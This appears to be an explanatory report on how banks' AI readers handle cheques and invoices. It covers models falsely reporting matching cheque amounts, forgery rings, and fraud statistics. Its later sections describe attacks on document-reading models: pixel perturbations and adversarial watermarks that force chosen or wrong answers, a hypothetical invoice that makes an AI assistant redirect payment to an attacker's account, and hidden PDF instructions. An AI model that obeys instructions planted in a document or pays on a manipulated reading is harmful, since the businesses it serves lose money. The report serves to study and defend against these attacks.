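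Asking for the two amounts in separate requests is not enough by itself. GPT-4.1's rate was 14.8% when both requests included the whole cheque, so how much of the cheque is shown appears to matter more than the number of requests. A bank could crop more accurately by first locating each field, as Halder and colleagues did at U.S. Bank. They treat the comparison of the two amounts as a fraud check to run after the software has extracted the fields.

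When Choi and colleagues looked at individual failures on the whole cheque, they found unusual gaps after the dollar sign, European-style 7s, 7s that were little more than a vertical stroke, and numerals too thick to read. No cheque produced a false match in eight or more of the ten conditions, and around 70% did so in only one to three. GPT-4.1's rate ranged from 2.1% to 6.2% across four versions of the instructions, but the researchers did not repeat identical requests, so they could not measure how much of this variation was chance.

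### Confidence that does not reveal the error

A bank could still catch a false match if the model gave it a low confidence score. However, the language model generates this score, a number from 0 to 100, in response to a prompt, and it does not necessarily reflect any calculation of how likely an error is.

GPT-4.1 gave higher confidence scores than usual when it wrongly reported matching amounts. When prompted for confidence scores in a separate run, it produced 55 false matches, with an average confidence of 94.9 in the numerals and 94.3 in the words, compared with 83.7 and 74.5 over all 243 cheques. Claude produced 44 false matches, on which its average confidence was lower than its overall average for the numerals (65.2 compared with 75.9) but higher for the words (79.0 compared with 66.5).

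Both models gave far more false matches in this run than in the whole-cheque test, perhaps because the prompt was different. The comparison is also a little rough because the researchers recorded missing confidence scores as zero.

The confidence results also help show which amount the models were reporting. Choi and colleagues calculated the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4.1's false matches, the gap was 0.93 on the numerals and 0.05 on the words. Its confidence was about 94% or 95% on both, so almost all of its numerals must have been wrong and around nine in ten or more of its words right. Some numerals were counted as wrong only because a missing label was treated as zero, but the pattern is still what one would expect if the model usually gave the amount written in words for both.

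Setting a confidence threshold did not improve either model's accuracy. When the researchers accepted only numerals with a confidence of at least 90%, 85.6% of the cheques remained for GPT-4.1, but its accuracy on them was 63.5%, compared with 67.9% on all of them. For Claude, 66.3% remained, and accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. A bank that used this threshold would have sent many cheques to clerks, and the readings it accepted would have been slightly less accurate.

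Confidence scores from Azure OCR, Microsoft's conventional text-reading service, were more useful. In two runs, the same threshold kept about 60% of the cheques and raised accuracy on the numerals from 92.2% to 98.6% in one and from 93.0% to 95.9% in the other. The researchers did not test whether these scores can be used to identify false matches specifically.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, found similar problems when it tested two other vision-language models on invoices and advertising order forms. When a right reading was paired with a wrong one, the right one had the higher stated confidence between 55% and 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Asking the same model five times and measuring how often its answers agreed worked no better, because many of its errors were the same every time.

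### Examples that improved accuracy and hid more mismatches

Choi and colleagues tried to reduce the errors without retraining the models. They put ten worked examples into a table, five with matching amounts and five with mismatched ones, and showed each model a picture of the table before the cheque. The examples included the true amounts, a model's answers and an explanation.

Both models became more accurate. The share of the 243 cheques on which both readings were right rose from 64.6% to 73.7% for GPT-4.1 and from 41.2% to 52.7% for Claude. False agreement fell from 7.0% to 0.4% for Claude, but for GPT-4.1 it rose from 2.9% to 9.5% even as accuracy improved.

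| Result | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with examples | Claude alone | Claude with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both amounts right | 157 | 179 | 100 | 128 |
| An error, but the amounts still differ | 79 | 41 | 126 | 114 |
| False agreement | 7 | 23 | 17 | 1 |

If a bank sends every mismatch to a clerk, all 243 cheques should go, according to their labels. Without the examples, GPT-4.1 would send 236. Adding them lowers that to 220, even though the model reads more cheques correctly. With Claude, the examples raise the number from 226 to 242. A bank that judged the examples only by accuracy would adopt them for both models, which would weaken the check for GPT-4.1.

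The increase in GPT-4.1's false matches is less certain than it looks. On the 124 cheques with two labels, its false matches rose from seven without examples to 11 with them, which could easily be chance. The other 12 of its 23 false matches with examples came from cheques with a missing label. Its accuracy gain was larger on the 124 cheques than on the full sample, at 23.4 percentage points. Claude's accuracy gain on those 124 cheques was 8.1 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

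Two other tables, with seven and five examples, also lowered false agreement for Claude and raised it for GPT-4.1. The seven-example table left out the true amounts and did not improve GPT-4.1's accuracy. Because the tables differ in both length and content, the study cannot show which difference affected the results.

A bank might instead ask the model directly whether the amounts conflict. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested this approach on written tax cases with inserted contradictions, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. When asked for the tax due, the four most accurate models ignored the contradiction and gave the original answer in 63% to 76% of cases. When asked to check the facts for conflicts, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. It is unknown whether this would work on cheques. The tax cases were clean text,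 but a model that misreads a 17 as a 20 on a cheque may misread it again when it checks.

### Newer models read the amounts better, but not uniformly

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both date from 2025. A second BNY paper, *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (Choi, George and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models on 124 mismatched cheques from the same public collection, apparently the same 124. The prompt told the models to read each amount independently and not to copy one to the other.

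| Model | Numerals right | Words right | Both right | Highest possible false agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7% | 83.1% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 97.6% | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0% | 100% | 96.0% | 4.0% |

The paper does not report how often models gave matching amounts for mismatched cheques, but its accuracy figures limit how often this could have happened. A model can only make this error if it misreads at least one of the two amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash could therefore have made it on at most five cheques. The limit for GPT-5.1 is too high to be informative, because most of its errors may have been ordinary misreadings that left the mismatch visible.

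Gemini reproduced both labels on 119 of the 124 cheques, so few of the labels are likely to be wrong. This matters for the first study because public collections contain labelling mistakes, and a model would be right to report matching amounts on a cheque wrongly labelled as mismatched. Choi, Paul and Singh had left Gemini out of the first study because BNY had closer commercial relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI.

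The newer models' results still depended on the language of the instructions. Translating the instructions into Korean, with the cheques still in English, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 83.9% to 76.6%, while Spanish instructions raised GPT-5.1's from 49.2% to 54.8%. On separate question-answering tasks, all three models' average confidence in their wrong answers was above 90%. Choi, George and colleagues did not report the models' confidence on the cheques.

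Tests on ordinary cheques cannot show whether a model will report matching amounts on a mismatched cheque, and they may reward the guessing that leads to this error. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested models on 750 computer-generated cheques for the insurer John Hancock. For reading the amount, GPT-5 scored 0.970, GPT-4.1 scored 0.963 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.874, on a scale where 1 means no missed or wrong readings. GPT-4.1's score rose to 0.994 when it was also given the output of a conventional text reader. The study did not include deliberately mismatched amounts. When the amounts match, a model that fills in an unclear numeral from the words will usually be right, so the test counts the guess as a success.

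### Whether banks rely on such readers

BNY has worked on applying language models to cheques. Choi and colleagues write that they first identified the problem in "proprietary banking workflows", whose data they could not release. In *BNY unveils updated Eliza platform*, Schwartz (2025) lists faster cheque processing among the tasks for the bank's in-house AI platform and reports that BNY uses models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This does not establish that BNY uses a language model to read the amounts on live cheques, or that it accepts the model's answers without another check.

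At JPMorgan Chase, language models appear to have a narrower role. Its payments division, J.P. Morgan, runs a lockbox service, which opens companies' incoming post and deposits the cheques. The service handles about 480 million documents and cheques a year. Tearsheet reports that it uses computer vision and machine learning to extract the payment data, and more recently added language models for difficult exceptions. The bank reports processing accuracy above 99.999%, but that figure covers all documents, so it is a poor measure of performance on mismatched cheques. If one document in 100,000 had mismatched amounts, a system could miss every one of them and still be 99.999% accurate.

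The errors in the BNY study were all misreadings, and the researchers did not test whether a fraudster could deliberately cause a model to report a false match. The large differences between the ten conditions make this plausible, but the researchers produced them by altering the images themselves with grids, crops and black boxes. A depositor controls the cheque and perhaps the photograph, but not the bank's instructions to the model. Hiding the numerals is the closest of these changes to something a depositor might do, and a bank can defend against it by rejecting any cheque with an unreadable amount before a language model guesses the amount.

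## How criminals forge and deposit cheques now

Most cheque fraud today involves stealing a cheque, altering or copying it, and depositing the result in an account that the thief can empty. The bank can accept the fraudulent cheque even when its software reads every field correctly.

### From stolen post to a deposit

Criminals steal many of the cheques from the post. The US Treasury bureau FinCEN collects reports of suspicious transactions, and its *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* analyses about 15,000 of them from banks and other institutions. It cites 299,020 complaints of mail theft in the year to February 2021, up 161% on the year before, and 412 robberies of mail carriers between October 2021 and October 2022. One Miami ring used stolen pass keys to open locked mailboxes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ring of Thieves Plead Guilty to Drug Trafficking, Bank Fraud*, its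 members raised the amounts on stolen cheques and cashed them with counterfeit identification.

FinCEN's analysts reviewed reports by hand to see what thieves did with stolen cheques. About 44% of the cases involved an altered cheque, 26% a counterfeit based on a stolen one, and 20% a fraudulent signature.

Alteration often means washing, in which the thief removes the ink with chemicals and writes in new details. *Washed Away*, a law review article, points out that the thief can leave the original signature in place. A $100 cheque to a plumber might become a $5,000 cheque to a stranger with the account holder's real signature, so software that compares signatures would not detect the change. FinCEN found that thieves most often changed the payee, which CAR and LAR do not read, and next most often the amount.

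A counterfeiter instead copies the account details from a stolen cheque onto a new one. One stolen cheque can supply the details for many counterfeits, so FinCEN warns that losses can be much higher.

FinCEN also sorts the methods by sophistication. The least sophisticated thieves cross out the payee's name and write in their own. Washing and counterfeiting are in the middle. The most sophisticated methods, which depend little on what the cheque looks like, are opening new accounts for the fraud, tricking victims into depositing the cheques, and recruiting insiders at a bank or the postal service.

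Thieves need an account to receive the money. Some open one online in the payee's name, or a similar one, using stolen or invented identity details. Others use a money mule, someone who moves stolen money through their own account, sometimes without knowing it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Responding to Counterfeit Instrument Scams and Mail-Related Check Fraud* describes a scam in which a fake client hires a law firm to collect a debt. The supposed debtor sends the firm a counterfeit cheque. The firm, a real bank customer, deposits it in good faith and pays the client before learning that it is worthless.

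FinCEN found that criminals preferred to deposit at cash machines or by remote deposit, where they could avoid bank staff. With remote deposit, nobody at the receiving bank handles the cheque, so staff can't notice that a counterfeit is on the wrong paper. Some criminals still use branches. *How a $10M check-fraud ring in Bronx exploited the homeless* (Pape, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that a crew recruited homeless people and walked them into branches to open accounts.

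Remote deposit also allows a fraud that requires no forgery. A customer who deposits a cheque by photo keeps the paper and can try to deposit it again at another bank. Both banks receive a genuine cheque and read it correctly. Each can search its own records for duplicates, but it needs an outside source to learn about the other deposit. The Atlanta Fed's *Drop in Check Volume Doesn't Mean Fraud Will Fall* (2024) mentions a Federal Reserve service that gives banks early notice when a US Treasury cheque may also have been presented at another institution. Banker & Tradesman's *Duplicate Check Presentations a New Wrinkle in Remote Deposit* reports that a duplicate costs the bank almost nothing if it is stopped on the first day, but the cost rises steeply from the second day on.

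### What the official figures count

The most recent official survey is Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), based on responses from 403 US financial institutions in the last quarter of 2025. The table compares its main figure for cheques with three from FinCEN.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | Surveyed institutions that reported attempted cheque fraud | Asked in late 2025 |
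| More than 680,000 | Reports to FinCEN about cheque fraud of any kind | 2022 |
| 15,417 | Reports to FinCEN that the sender marked as linked to mail theft | 27 February to 31 August 2023 |
| $688 million | Money involved in those 15,417 reports, including failed attempts | As above |

Only debit cards, at 75%, had a higher figure than cheques in the survey. The survey counts a bank that saw one forged cheque the same as one that saw ten thousand, so these figures don't measure how many cheques were forged or how much money was lost. The margin of error is six percentage points. Federal Reserve Financial Services cautions that the survey is not independent research, because it sells payment services to the institutions it surveyed.

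Counterfeiting was increasing at 32% of the institutions surveyed, washing at 21% and payee forgery at 18%. The report also states that 89% of respondents had experienced payee forgery and 83% had experienced washing. These cannot be shares of all the institutions surveyed, because only 63% saw any attempted cheque fraud, so they presumably leave out institutions that had not reported any.

FinCEN's $688 million total is a poor guide to losses. Many institutions reported the full value of cheques they never paid, and some money may be counted twice, once when it entered an account and once when it left. The average report involved $44,774 and the median $14,215, so a minority of large reports accounts for much of the total. American Banker's *FinCEN analyzed 15,000 check fraud cases. Here's what they found* concludes that it is unclear how much criminals stole.

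Cheque fraud has clearly grown, but estimates of how much vary widely. The Richmond Fed, citing FinCEN, says it has more than doubled since 2020, even though the number of cheques the Federal Reserve processes fell by 82% over 30 years. The Federal Reserve's web page on cheque fraud cites a Treasury figure of a 385% increase, or nearly fivefold, between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2023. The two figures probably measure different things. Reports can also increase because banks have become more alert, and FinCEN had asked them to look for mail theft.

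### Cheques altered or generated with AI

Criminals can also alter the image of a cheque instead of the paper. FedPayments Improvement's *Balancing the Risks and Benefits of Generative AI in Combating Check Fraud*, part of the Federal Reserve's toolkit, describes how criminals use generative AI to edit images of stolen cheques so that the usual signs of washing are less visible, create counterfeits modelled on real cheques, and copy signatures from other documents. They may also use AI to write scripts that deposit cheques at several institutions before the first one comes back unpaid.

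The toolkit draws on expert interviews and public research, but it gives no cases and no estimate of how often any of this happens. It describes indirect uses as more common, such as writing convincing emails that trick people into giving up their account details. AI may have contributed to the rise in counterfeiting in the 2026 survey, but its figures do not separate AI-made counterfeits from those made with ordinary software and a printer.

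Forging a cheque image does not require generative AI. Gjomemo, Malik and colleagues (2014) described a purely digital forgery attack in *Digital Check Forgery Attacks on Client Check Truncation Systems*. (Truncation means replacing the paper cheque with an image.) They attributed the weakness to the combination of banks accepting images in place of paper, improved image-editing technology, and customers controlling the device and software that produce the image. When a teller scans a cheque at a branch, the bank knows that the image shows a piece of paper, but in remote deposit it has to trust the customer's device for that.

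In 2014, Gjomemo and colleagues argued that a digital forgery is more likely to succeed than a conventional one. They worked through an example of the attack and found several leading banks vulnerable. *Remote Check Truncation Systems* (Malik, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2020) still described remote deposit as open to a wide range of attacks, including digital forgery. Banks have had time to change their apps since then, and neither paper can show how many remain vulnerable in 2026.

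The 2014 result also gives some reason to believe that someone attacking a cheque reader can get an altered image to a bank without printing it, as Balkanski and colleagues supposed. But a forged amount is large and legible, so it would survive compression that might destroy a 27-pixel perturbation.

### The Florida ring

A recent prosecution shows that a group can defraud many banks without using AI or tricking a cheque reader. *Nineteen Individuals Plead Guilty to Statewide Bank Fraud Conspiracy*, published by the U.S. Department of Justice in July 2026, describes a case against associates of a Florida street gang called the Trap Boys. From at least July 2021 to November 2023, they defrauded about 26 banks and more than 200 victims, including law firms, school districts and state agencies.

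The conspirators stole cheques from people and businesses. They used cheque-writing software to alter some and make up others, changing the banks, the businesses and the amounts. They used automated systems and online databases to look up businesses' balances, transaction histories and cheque numbers. They also recruited accomplices who handed over their own account numbers, debit cards and passwords, and then deposited the cheques at dozens of banks and credit unions.

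The Justice Department does not explain which checks each bank ran, but many of these cheques could pass because they carried real businesses' details, and the ring knew enough about the businesses' accounts to choose believable amounts and cheque numbers. The deposits went into real people's accounts. A cheque reader could get every field right, and nothing it read would look unusual.

The U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 notice *Gang Member Pleads Guilty To Conspiracy To Commit Bank Fraud* gives more detail about one member, Tyler Jacob. His cheques ranged from about $10,000 to $100,000. He told recruits how to deposit and withdraw the money without the bank noticing, and paid them a share. According to the notice, the group deposited about $50,000 a week in fraudulent cheques, with an intended loss of at least $550,000. The scheme lasted two years, but deposits at that rate would reach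 $550,000 in 11 weeks, so either the weekly figure describes a busy period or the total is a minimum that prosecutors could prove.

The banks caught some of the cheques. Police Magazine's *Law Enforcement Breaks Up Florida Gang's Check Fraud Ring* (2024) reports that when deputies arrested Jacob at a petrol station in June 2022, they found cheques that had come back marked as altered, along with 27 debit cards in other people's names. The conspiracy continued for another 17 months after his arrest.

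According to the Justice Department, the FBI and the county sheriff's office began investigating the gang in 2023 after several retaliatory shootings. When they made arrests, they found large quantities of other people's cheques, cards and bank statements, which led them to the wider scheme. In January 2024 they searched Jacob's home, where they found printers, scanners and cheque-writing software, and caught Jacob shredding evidence.

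Coaching depositors seems to be common in such schemes. *A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on* (Pape, 2026) describes how the Florida recruits were drilled to avoid setting off bank alerts. *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions* (Pape, 2026) covers a separate federal indictment that quotes text messages used to get deposits past the fraud controls of nine institutions, including Bank of America and M&T.

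### A correct reading of a forged cheque

Suppose a thief washes a $100 cheque and writes $5,000 in both numerals and words. CAR and LAR should both return $5,000 with high confidence, so comparing them will reveal no conflict. The software has read the cheque correctly, but the account holder never agreed to pay that amount. With the $401 cheque, by contrast, the software misread a correctly written amount as $701.

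Reading a cheque accurately therefore does not show that it is genuine. A confidence score does not help, because it estimates whether the characters were read correctly, not who wrote them. A better reader would make adversarial cheques harder to produce but would not help detect washed ones, and it might even help counterfeiters. AT&T's readers in the 1990s rejected a much smaller share of machine-printed business cheques than of a natural mix. If modern readers also reject print less often, a neatly printed counterfeit is less likely to reach a clerk than a genuine cheque in bad handwriting.

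A bank needs other evidence to detect a forgery. FedPayments Improvement's *In-Clearing Check Fraud Prevention* describes machine-learning systems that look for unusual cheque numbers, payees and amounts, and estimate from the image how likely a forgery is. *Detecting Fraudulent Bank Checks* proposes automated methods for spotting two kinds of forgery that are harder to see in a scan than on paper: changes to erasable ink, and signatures that someone has scanned and printed.

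The two kinds of fraud can overlap, because a forgery detector is also a model. A counterfeit designed to get past the detector is an adversarial example in the broad sense, even if CAR and LAR read it correctly. A model can also misread a forged cheque. For example, a thief may change only the amount in words, and a vision-language model may wrongly classify it as matching the figures.

### Would a thief bother to fool the reader?

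Earlier researchers had suggested that an attacker could make a neural network read a larger amount than the one on a cheque. Gilmer and colleagues objected that cheque fraud already exists and does not depend on fooling a model. They added that if a teller sees that the image does not match the transaction, the bank will reverse the payment more quickly. A criminal may therefore do better with a traditional forgery.

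They also argue that an attacker facing a guarded entrance with face recognition would prefer a good disguise, which fools both the camera and the guard, to a pair of glasses that fools only the camera. A well-washed cheque can likewise fool both the software and a clerk.

Forgery also brings in more money. The misreadings that Balkanski and colleagues published gained at most $300, while even the smallest of Jacob's cheques was for about $10,000. An attacker could presumably start with a bigger cheque, and changing the first digit of $40,100 to a 7 would gain $30,000. But nobody has published a test on cheques chosen for profit, and banks are more likely to review a large deposit.

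The argument that banks would reverse an adversarial cheque faster is weaker. Someone still has to look at the image, and a bank that trusts its software may not do so until the account holder complains. A stolen cheque can prompt complaints from both the account holder and the payee who never received the money. An adversarial cheque pays the right person too much, which a busy company could take a while to notice. Once someone compares the image with the payment, though, the error is obvious, whereas a washed cheque can leave the two banks arguing for months over who should bear the loss.

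The main reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that automation lets a criminal repeat a method that works. A forger has to make each cheque convincing, whereas exploiting a flaw in widely used software might work at every bank that has the software. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, partly supports this view in a separate section of their paper. He argues that for security, how many errors a model makes usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

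The known attack on cheque readers does poorly by that standard, because every cheque needs its own long search and nobody has shown that the resulting images also fool a second product. The attacker would also need a supply of genuine cheques and accounts to deposit them in. Forgers also have trouble getting enough accounts, which is why the Florida ring spent so much effort on recruiting. Gilmer and colleagues note that if an attacker repeats a method that does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model on them.

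Forgery already spreads easily. A case study in the Federal Reserve's toolkit describes criminals who posted images of fraudulent cheques for sale online and showed off pictures of deposit slips to attract followers. Forging the image on a computer, as Gjomemo and colleagues did, also removes the need for paper and printing. Automation is a good reason to worry about cheque fraud, but at present it makes ordinary forgery more dangerous than adversarial perturbations. That could change if someone found a perturbation that worked on many cheques without a new search for each.

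There appears to be no publicly confirmed crime in which someone used an adversarial perturbation to make a bank misread a cheque. The method is absent from FinCEN's list and from the Justice Department's accounts of the Florida and Miami rings. This fits the view that criminals have easier options, but it is limited evidence because such fraud could go unrecorded. FinCEN's analysis covers cheques stolen from the post, so it would miss a customer who altered the image of a cheque that was rightfully theirs. A bank that found it had paid $701 on a $401 cheque might also correct the amount as a reading error without suspecting fraud.

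## Invoices altered to mislead document-reading models

A cheque shows its amount in a known place, but an invoice can contain dozens of numbers, such as quantities, tax, discounts and an old balance. Software that pays invoices has to work out which number is the amount due and whom to pay. Some models do this by taking an image of the page and answering a question such as "What is the total due?" In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) altered the pixels of invoices so that two such models gave an answer the researchers had chosen. They knew everything about the models and the question, and on one model they succeeded almost every time. The answers they chose were stock phrases rather than sums of money.

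### Answering a question instead of copying characters

A conventional character reader turns the page into text, and a second program searches that text for the total. If the payment is wrong, a company can check the extracted text to see which step failed. Pix2Struct and Donut, the models that Pintore and colleagues attacked, take an image of the page and a question about it and produce the answer directly, with no extracted text to check. Pix2Struct adds the question to the top of the image as a printed heading, while Donut receives it separately as text.

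This design saves computing time and avoids passing a misread character from one program to the next. But any part of the page can influence the answer, including logos, stamps and blank paper. The 2020 attack on cheque readers had to reshape the ink of the amount, whereas with a question-answering model, a change in one corner of the page can alter the answer about a number elsewhere.

### Software that can pay

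A wrong answer does little harm if a clerk checks it against the invoice before paying. That check is lost when an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, can also send the money.

Both businesses and consumers can use AI agents that make payments. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes accounts-payable agents for companies. One extracts the data from an invoice, another checks it against purchase orders and contracts, and another executes the payment. For shoppers, Google has published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes agents that browse catalogues, fill a cart and pay without a person approving each step. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026)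 reports that one of AP2's sample shopping agents asks the user to confirm the cart, while another buys when the user is absent. It is unclear how many payments such agents now make without review.

*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, describes a hypothetical attack on a company whose assistant extracts details from invoices and passes them to a system that schedules payments. An attacker sends an invoice that causes the assistant to replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. Staff cannot check every invoice, so the company pays the attacker. The company's bank would receive a genuine instruction from its customer, with no forged signature or altered cheque to detect.

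### How to optimise an invoice for one answer

Pintore and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access to each model, including how it resizes and adjusts the image, and knows the exact question it will be asked. Knowing the question is plausible if a company's system asks the same one about every invoice. The attacker can alter only the invoice, and does so before sending it, so encryption and integrity checks would not detect the alteration.

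Let *x* be the picture of the invoice, *q* the question and *y*\* the answer the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a perturbation *δ* that solves this problem:

minimise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *q*, *y*\*), with no pixel value changing by more than *ε*

The loss *L* measures how unlikely the model is to give the answer the attacker wants. The model writes its answer in short pieces called tokens, and *L* is the sum of −ln(*p*) over the tokens of the wanted answer, where *p* is the probability the model gives each one. If that answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50, the loss is 4.61 + 0.69 = 5.30. If the perturbation raises the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16 and the model gives the attacker's answer.

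SCAR, the method used on the cheques, had to flip pixels one at a time and query the software to see the effect. With white-box access, the attacker can instead calculate how a small change to every pixel would affect the loss. The attack shifts all the pixels slightly in the directions that lower the loss, pulls back any that exceed the limit, rounds the values to whole brightness levels and repeats. Pix2Struct and Donut do not binarise the page, so they still receive faint changes that a cheque reader would erase.

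On Donut, this loss stopped falling before the model gave the wanted answer, so the researchers designed another. The new loss averages the gaps between each wanted token's score and the highest score in its position. The gap is zero where the wanted token already scores highest. If two wanted tokens score 6 and 9 and their highest-scoring alternatives score 9 and 7, the gaps are 3 and 0, and the loss is 1.5. The optimisation then works only on the first token, which is still wrong.

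The researchers tested two forms of the attack. One made faint changes across the whole page, shifting brightness by up to 8 levels out of 255 for Pix2Struct and up to 32 for Donut. The other changed only a square patch in the bottom right corner, by up to 96 levels. Each side of the patch was 15% of the length of the page's shorter side, so it would cover about 1.6% of an A4 invoice. A change of 96 levels is visible, but the patch might pass for a stamp or a badly printed logo.

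### Results on 1,000 invoices

The test used 1,000 documents from a public collection of real invoices, with five questions per document. A targeted attack counted as a success only if the model's answer exactly matched the one the attacker wanted. The table gives the results for changing one answer.

| Where the pixels changed | Pix2Struct | Donut |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | Nearly 100% | Just under 80% |
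| Corner patch | Almost 100% | Under 20% |

Answers to the other questions about the same invoice mostly stayed the same. This could help a fraudster, since an invoice with one wrong field and four right ones looks normal. But it also means the attacker has to plan for every answer the company will use. When the attack tried to control more answers at once, its success rate fell gradually on Pix2Struct, and on Donut it was close to zero with just two answers.

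Pintore and colleagues found that an attack optimised to spoil the answers to several questions did not spoil the answers to other questions, though they had hoped it would. A company that asks for the subtotal, the tax and the total, and checks that they add up, would therefore force the attacker to control all three answers. The researchers did not test whether the attack still works when the same question is reworded, so it is unknown whether varying the wording would help.

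Making the model give any wrong answer, rather than a specific one, took less work, and a single round of optimisation was often enough for one question. But a random wrong total is of little use to a fraudster because it is unlikely to match the purchase order.

The results are weaker evidence that the attack could steal money than the success rates suggest. The researchers used five target phrases in a fixed order, beginning with "No Answer", so the single-answer results apparently all concern that phrase. An invoice system that received it would probably send the invoice to a clerk. Pintore and colleagues state that the method extends to any text, including amounts chosen for fraud. That is plausible, because the optimisation treats a digit like any other token. But they did not test an amount, where every digit must be right and the page displays a competing number, or a bank account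 number, which is longer still.

Both models also read the unaltered invoices poorly. On a scale where 100 means every answer matches the correct one, Pix2Struct scored 51 and Donut 41. Neither is accurate enough to pay bills unaided, and the study does not show whether a model that is accurate enough would be as easy to fool.

The altered invoices would reach a victim in a more realistic way than the altered cheques. The researchers saved each invoice as an ordinary image file and gave it to an unmodified public copy of the model. Suppliers often send invoices as files, so the perturbation may not have to still work after being printed and photographed, which is the main difficulty in fooling a character reader with printed text. The company's software might still resize or compress the file before the model receives it.

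### When the attacker sees only the transcription

An outsider would normally lack white-box access. Sun and colleagues' August 2026 attack on DeepSeek-OCR used only the model's transcriptions. Their method makes two versions of the page, one with a pattern of random noise added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares the transcriptions. If one is closer to what the attacker wants, the method changes the page in that direction. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each using four patterns and one further query to check progress.

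The attack failed on all nine pages of the untargeted pilot. The reported targeted runs on Chinese pages did not change the transcription. On a demonstration page, a targeted attack shortened the transcription from 4,182 characters to 1,151 but did not produce the target phrase.

The threshold in the untargeted pilot was very strict. An attack counted as a success only if the new transcription was at most 5% similar to the original, where

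similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both transcriptions

Suppose an invoice has 1,000 characters and the model misreads one digit of the total. The similarity would be 2 × 999 ÷ 2,000, or 99.9%, so the attack would count as a failure even though the company would pay the wrong amount. Zero successes out of nine is therefore weak evidence that the model would read amounts correctly.

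The failure of the targeted attacks is more relevant to fraud, and the same arithmetic helps explain it. An attacker who wants to change one digit starts with a transcription that is already 99.9% similar to the target. Until that digit changes, the noise patterns may all produce the same text, so the attacker can't tell how to adjust the noise. A white-box attacker avoids this problem by measuring small rises in a token's probability long before the text changes.

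### Watermarks that spoil the answer to any question

*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that removes the need for the attacker to know what question the model will be asked. The attack hides the perturbation in a visible watermark that repeats the word "confidential" across the page and covers about 8% of it.

A vision-language model converts each small region of the page into a list of numbers, which its language component uses to answer. Han and colleagues adjusted the brightness of the pixels inside the watermark's letters to make these lists as different as possible from those for the clean page. This requires white-box access only to the component that converts the image.

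The test covered two models and used 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages from a general document collection. The table shows how often a model that had answered a question correctly on the clean page gave a wrong answer, an irrelevant answer or no answer on the altered page.

| Watermark | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| With random noise in the letters | 5.21% | 8.29% |
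| Adversarial | 96.81% | 71.93% |

The adversarial watermark misled the models without hiding the text. Fifteen volunteers judged everything on the page readable in about 98% of their ratings, compared with 99% for clean pages. In a smaller test, the researchers moved the watermark almost entirely into blank areas, and it still spoiled 99% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers, but only 22% of InternVL2.5's.

An attacker would need to know which model the company uses. A watermark made for InternVL2.5 spoiled 50% of answers from a smaller version of the same model, but only 11% from Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 5% for an ordinary watermark. Shrinking the page so that its longer side had between 1,280 and 1,920 pixels cut the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 98% to between 17% and 25%. Shrinking helped much less on InternVL2.5, and watermarks optimised for several sizes regained some of the lost success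 on Qwen2.5-VL.

The attacker also cannot control which wrong answer the model gives. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL returned "100,000,000 pounds" when the correct figure was 26,761. An error that large could disrupt a company's payments, but the company would probably notice it before paying.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) found that altered images changed models' answers far more often than they produced the answer the attacker wanted. They optimised images to make four small models produce a chosen phrase in response to many different questions, then used a second model to transfer the effect to ordinary pictures, including a scanned bill. The altered pictures changed 66.4% of 6,615 answers. Only 0.756% of the answers contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. When shown the bill, one model made up account and bank details, although the attack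 was meant to make it ask for a card number.

Pintore and colleagues had much more control over the model's answer than Liu and Lao because they fitted each invoice to one model and one question. Liu and Lao wanted a perturbation that would work for many questions and could be moved to a new picture, and they lost nearly all of that control. With the methods published so far, a fraudster who wants a model to read a particular amount from an invoice would have to prepare that invoice for a known model and a known question.

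### Instructions written in the document

Prompt injection is another way to mislead the same software. The attacker puts written instructions in a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. These instructions are in ordinary language, unlike a perturbation, which changes pixel values in ways that mean nothing to a person. The attacker does not need to know the model's internals, and the same words can work on many models.

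Some of these instructions are invisible to people. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a set of test documents for detecting them, treats the problem as a mismatch between what a person sees in a PDF and what software extracts from it. Hidden text can therefore affect only software that extracts the text stored in the PDF, whereas a perturbation, which changes the pixels, can affect only software that reads an image of the page.

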